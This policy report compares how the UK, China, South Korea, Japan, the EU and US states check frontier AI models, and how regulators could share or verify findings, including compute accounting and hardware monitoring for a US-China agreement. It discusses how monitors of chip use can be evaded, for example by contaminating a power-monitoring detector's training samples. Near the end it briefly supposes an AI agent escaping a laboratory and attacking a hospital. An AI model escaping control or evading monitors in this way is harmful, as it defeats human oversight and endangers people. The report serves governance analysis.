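The UK could learn of the hacking ability first. If the developer gives the institute early access, government testers might see the ability before any customer does and suggest better safeguards. Without early access, British officials would learn of the update on launch day with everyone else, and would learn of the hacking ability only if the company mentioned it.

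The CAC would probably learn that an update was coming, but not necessarily that it was dangerous. Chinese rules call for a new security assessment when a provider adds functions that could affect public opinion, and TC260 wants providers to repeat their own assessment after an important model update. Providers must also correct their algorithm registration within ten working days if the registered details change. But a dangerous model could pass all the required test questions, because they cover what the model writes and not which networks it can enter.

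In South Korea, if the model counts as high-performance, the developer would have to assess the hacking risk and include the assessment in the results it submits to the ministry. The developer could launch the model before the ministry had read them. If the government extends the grace period, the ministry would normally not investigate a thin or missing assessment until someone had been seriously harmed. These duties would not apply to a model below the threshold, even if it were very good at hacking.

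Japanese officials would probably read about the update in the news. They could then ask the developer for details but would depend on its willingness to answer. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, would probably require a new assessment before release.

### The case for light supervision and the case for binding checks

British ministers argue that a national law would have limited effect and could do harm. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said in December that it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He rejected compulsory independent testing because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and British rules could restrict the UK's access to models made there (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Losing access would also hurt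 security, since defenders need the best models to find flaws in their own systems.

Smith supports this argument with research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures suggest that frontier AI regulation has a modest effect on releases. The UK had no frontier AI law that could explain its 7%, and European rules on data and competition may account for part of the four-point gap with the EU. The leading American developers still sell in the EU despite its much heavier duties, so a British duty to share models with the institute seems unlikely to drive them out by itself.

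The Commons committee accepts that most advanced models come from companies outside British jurisdiction, but it still wants powers to obtain models and to stop a release, independent verification of safety claims, and compulsory incident reports. It argues that people will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that elected governments should decide which risks society accepts. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called in September for an oversight body with enforcement powers that would regulate the whole AI supply chain.

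Japan's government makes a more openly economic case for its approach. It wants Japan to be the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI, and its law encourages voluntary action over strict regulation, according to the OECD's policy database. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reported that the government had signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024. Guidance is quicker to change than a statute, but it works best on companies that already want to cooperate, and a supervisor needs powers mainly for those that don't.

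South Korea has passed binding rules but still ended up close to Japan's position. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly. A critic in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

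Korean companies have reason to complain about unclear rules. By late September, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency duties (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). But confusion over how to label AI-generated images is a poor reason to delay safety duties for the few developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers can afford lawyers and already write similar assessments for California and the EU. The ministry could give small companies more time to comply with the labeling rules and start enforcing Article 32 in January.

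China's experience suggests that checks before launch need not stifle an industry. Its developers have released many of the best open-weight models while their public chatbots went through registration. The comparison is imperfect, because a content test costs less than a serious test for biological or hacking risks, and a company can publish weights abroad without running a chatbot at home. Still, companies must by law submit evidence to the CAC before the public can use their services, whereas they have no such duty to British testers. The CAC could add a test for dangerous capabilities to this process without creating a new regulator.

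## Relying on, and checking, findings made in another country

The EU's AI Office, a California official and a Korean inspector may all supervise the same developer. They can each repeat the same checks, or rely on one another's work if they trust the people who did it. The United States and China lack that trust, so each would want evidence that the other could not easily fake.

### Sharing work between regulators that trust each other

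Regulators have five main ways to avoid duplicate checks, listed here from the lightest to the most ambitious.

| Approach | Legal basis today | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Map one rulebook onto another, clause by clause | None needed; anyone can draw up the comparison | A match on paper binds no regulator |
| Accept documents written for another regime | Partial: an EU Model Report includes available reports from outside evaluators, which could come from abroad; Illinois can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules | No regulator has to treat a foreign document as proof; the Illinois option does not cover foreign rules |
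| Recognise each other's assessors | Article 39 of the AI Act allows foreign assessment bodies under an international agreement, but only for high-risk systems | No agreed qualifications for auditors of frontier developers |
| Inspect jointly | The Commission can appoint outside experts to test a model | No agreement gives a foreign regulator the right to take part |
| Treat the other regime's findings as equivalent | None for frontier models | The United States has no binding federal regime to recognise |

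Rules in different jurisdictions are harder to map onto each other than their similar wording suggests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost every jurisdiction it studied addresses the same four functions in similar terms, but the rules differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea define the models they cover by a property of the model itself and add a numerical trigger. Two clauses on risk assessment can therefore read alike but apply to different models.

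Confidentiality rules limit the more ambitious approaches. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. California's statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It does not list foreign regulators, so the AI Office could not count on California to forward a report about a dangerous model.

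A developer can avoid many of these limits by sending the same file to both regulators or consenting to an exchange between them. This would work for a routine review but would be less useful in an investigation, when the developer has a reason to keep the regulators from comparing its answers.

### One safety framework for Europe and America

A developer can use one master framework for the EU Code and the state laws. Both call for a framework that covers risk thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the people responsible. California also asks developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, and the framework can cite the Code in that description.

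The master text must follow the broader rule on each point. It must cover harmful manipulation, which the Code makes compulsory but the states do not list as a catastrophic risk. It must also cover internal use, which California and Illinois include but EU law might not.

Publication rules are harder to reconcile, because the states require the company to publish the framework itself and can penalise it for failing to follow it. If the company makes a precise promise to satisfy the AI Office and then breaks it, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million in California.

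A cautious lawyer might write a detailed framework for the EU and a less detailed one for the US states. This could be lawful if both were accurate, but an Illinois auditor would then check the company only against the less detailed one. The auditor should ask for both versions and an explanation of each difference.

Even a shared framework would not replace the EU's Model Report. A company could adopt the shortest deadline that applies to each kind of incident, but it would still have to report each incident separately to each authority.

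### How aviation regulators rely on each other

When an American manufacturer designs an aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. A foreign regulator must also approve the design before the manufacturer can export the aircraft to that regulator's jurisdiction. GAO's *FAA Should Evaluate Effectiveness of the International Validation Process* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the agreements that make this second approval easier. The United States has such agreements with the EU and 22 other partners.

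The agreements with the five largest export markets match the amount of checking to the risk. For a small change to an approved design, the importing regulator can accept the FAA's decision without an application. Riskier products get a "streamlined" validation, in which the regulator reviews the application but does little technical work. Four of the five agreements set deadlines for this review, ranging from 15 to 45 working days. New designs and technologies get a full technical validation, which has no deadline. Each country keeps control of its own safety rules.

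Cooperation has also brought the rules closer together. In an earlier comparison, GAO found that the American and European processes for certifying new airliners were largely similar, and credited a 2008 agreement with helping to harmonise them.

The system's worst failure involved the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the design and other regulators validated it, but two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Twelve of the 14 industry organisations that GAO interviewed said the crashes had reduced foreign regulators' trust in the FAA. Those regulators began requesting more data, and approval times became unpredictable.

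Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions before it cleared the Boeing 737 Max to return to service, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). The US regulator, the FAA, set up a joint review with NASA and foreign authorities, which produced JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) in just over four months. AirInsight reports that the 28-member team included officials from China and the EU and was highly critical of Boeing and the FAA. Regulators could investigate a serious AI incident in the same way, provided the developer's home government let foreign experts see the files.

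The agreements call for regulators to audit samples of each other's certification work, which guards against misplaced trust. But several years after the crashes, FAA officials told GAO that they and their partners were still in the early stages of doing this. An AI agreement should include such audits from the start. Politics can also disrupt a technical system. Hepher and Plucinska report that President Trump threatened to decertify Canadian business jets unless Canada approved several American models.

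If AI regulation followed the aviation model, the AI Office could accept a British or American test of a minor update but run its own tests on a model with new capabilities. These tests would need deadlines, because a developer may replace a model before open-ended testing finishes.

### One audit for five medical-device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program is a closer model for checking how a developer runs its organisation. One audit covers a manufacturer's quality-management system for up to five markets: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains how it works.

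The five regulators jointly decide which private firms may carry out audits. They assess each firm every year and send officials to watch some of its audits. The officials judge whether the auditors do their job properly, but do not help them or judge the manufacturer. Manufacturers choose and pay their auditors, as developers will in Illinois, but in this system the regulators have a direct way to catch lenient auditors.

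The auditors begin with ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, and add the national rules of each country where the manufacturer sells. They grade each failure from 1 to 5 and use a standard report template. Each regulator then decides for itself what the report proves:

- Canada requires certification under the programme for most classes of device.
- The United States accepts the report in place of a routine inspection, but still inspects when it suspects a problem.
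- Japan can use it to waive a site visit.
- Brazil will not use it if the manufacturer failed Brazil's own previous inspection, until the manufacturer passes a new one.

According to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, the programme's governing council judged it viable after a three-year pilot that ended in 2016. The council was judging its own programme, and it assessed whether the scheme could work, not whether it made patients safer. The EU and the UK are still observers, so they do not use its audit reports in place of their own checks. The FDA still inspects makers of devices that contain drugs, because different rules apply to them.

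An AI version of the device programme could examine a developer's security, incident procedures and adherence to its framework once, then record the findings separately against EU, Californian and Korean rules. It would save less work at first than the original, because frontier AI has no equivalent of ISO 13485. The American standard INCITS is drafting might eventually provide one. Auditors would also have to leave the testing of each model to specialists.

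### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new International AI Organization to certify that a country has adopted minimum safety rules and can enforce them. National regulators would continue to supervise companies, although a small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies on its behalf.

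Trade restrictions would pressure countries to join. Participating countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them. They could also require every certified country to impose these restrictions. A country that stopped enforcing the restrictions would then risk losing its certificate, so enforcement would not depend on governments agreeing to punish each violation.

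The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses whether countries' measures against money laundering work in practice. This kind of assessment could be useful in AI because a law can look demanding on paper but have little effect. In South Korea, for example, an assessor could examine inspections as well as the statute, and would find that the ministry has mostly postponed the inspections.

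Trager and colleagues recognise several weaknesses. Powerful countries have conflicting interests and might use the organisation to learn about rivals' technology. Leaving inspections to national authorities reduces that danger, but the experts who write the standards may still need to know how the best models work. If a key market left, others might follow. Border controls also work less well on software than on physical goods.

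A further problem is that leading developers are concentrated in the United States. If the United States stayed out, its partners would have to give up American models or drop the ban, and many would probably drop it. The proposal depends on agreement among the main AI powers, so it is better suited to spreading a shared standard than to creating one.

### Counting computing power

Countries that distrust each other could start with compute accounting, which compares the work each country declares with what its chips could have done. Inspectors count the chips, estimate how much they could have computed, and subtract every use they can confirm. If little capacity remains, the operator could not have carried out a large secret training run on those chips.

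Suppose inspectors find 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Records suggest that they ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP

The operator declared one training run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which leaves 1.9×10^26 unexplained. That is enough for another run above the American states' threshold, but there may be innocent explanations. One is that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP that took 1.5×10^25. At the same ratio, the operator's declared run would have used 1.8×10^26, leaving 1.3×10^26 unexplained.

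Suppose the inspectors also confirm that the chips used 1.0×10^26 FLOP to answer customers' questions. About 3×10^25 FLOP remains unexplained, enough to train a model above the EU threshold. But if the chips ran at 35% of peak speed instead of 40%, the total would fall by 3.9×10^25 FLOP, which is more than the gap. The inspectors would have a reason to ask for better records, but no proof of a secret training run.

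The calculation does not show what the work was for, since the same amount of computing could train a medical model or a hacking agent. It also cannot show whether a model is safe, and it covers only the chips the inspectors know about.

### Checking what the chips did

The chips, their power supply or the training records could provide better evidence about the work itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are among the least mature.

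In attestation, a chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement about the software it is running. An inspector checks the signature and compares the software with the operator's declaration. Nvidia's H100 chip already has much of what this requires, but Ansari notes that existing versions did not support work spread across many chips, such as frontier training. Researchers have also repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors. China would have more reason to doubt the results if an American company had designed the chip and its keys.

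An inspector could also repeat parts of a declared training run. During training, the developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record which data it used between them. The inspector would pick some intervals, rerun the training on a computer cluster both sides trust, and check that the resulting weights match the saved ones closely enough. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified interval.

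Replaying a run takes a lot of computing. At the speeds in the example, repeating 1% of the declared run on 1,000 chips would take about 35 days. A successful replay would support the account of that run but would not rule out a second run elsewhere.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that depends less on the chip itself. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned the pattern of permitted work, such as answering queries, and raised an alarm when the current differed from that pattern. In a continuous test, the software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

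The method depends on a clean recording of permitted work. The software set its alarm threshold using 340 five-second samples. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training, the software missed every sample of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. The experiment used a small model on one chip, and did not test whether the software could catch an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade it.

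| Method | What it could establish | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now, but not for a company's own data centres |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips present match the declaration | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Compute accounting | Whether declared work explains the chips' capacity | Rated "medium" feasibility in June 2025, with less than a year of work needed |
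| Power-supply monitoring | Whether a chip does only the declared kinds of work | Experiment on one chip in November 2026 |
| Attestation | Which software a chip ran | Needs research before it could withstand a hostile state |
| Meter built into the chip | How many operations the chip performed | Needs 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years to spread widely |
| Replaying training records | Whether the declared run took place as described | Needs research |

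Even perfect monitoring of known chips would miss hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace many of the rest with further work, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Nobody knows whether any of these are together in a secret data centre.

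The lower the limit in a treaty, the harder it would be to detect violations, because smaller data centres are harder to find by satellite. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on hotels and supermarkets. At the speed in the example, 1,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 290 days, and 10,000 chips would reach the states' threshold of 10^26 in the same time.

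### What the United States and China agreed

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held an AI dialogue in September 2026. After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House said they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment on this (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). In its own account of the talks, China said the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

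The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). By early December, neither government had published terms for verifying compliance. No public text commits either side to declare its chips, admit inspectors or open its training records.

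A communication channel between governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese hospital, the US government could quickly tell China that it had not ordered the attack. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe this, because the channel gives it no right to see the laboratory's logs.

The two countries' cooperation on aviation gives some reason to think they could go further. They already have an agreement for validating each other's aircraft, and Chinese officials helped review the 737 MAX. For AI, they could begin by exchanging lists of data centres above 10 megawatts. Each side could check the other's list by satellite without sending an inspector or revealing how its models work. The lists would not show what the chips were doing, but if a large site were missing from one, the other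 side could ask about that site through the new channel.
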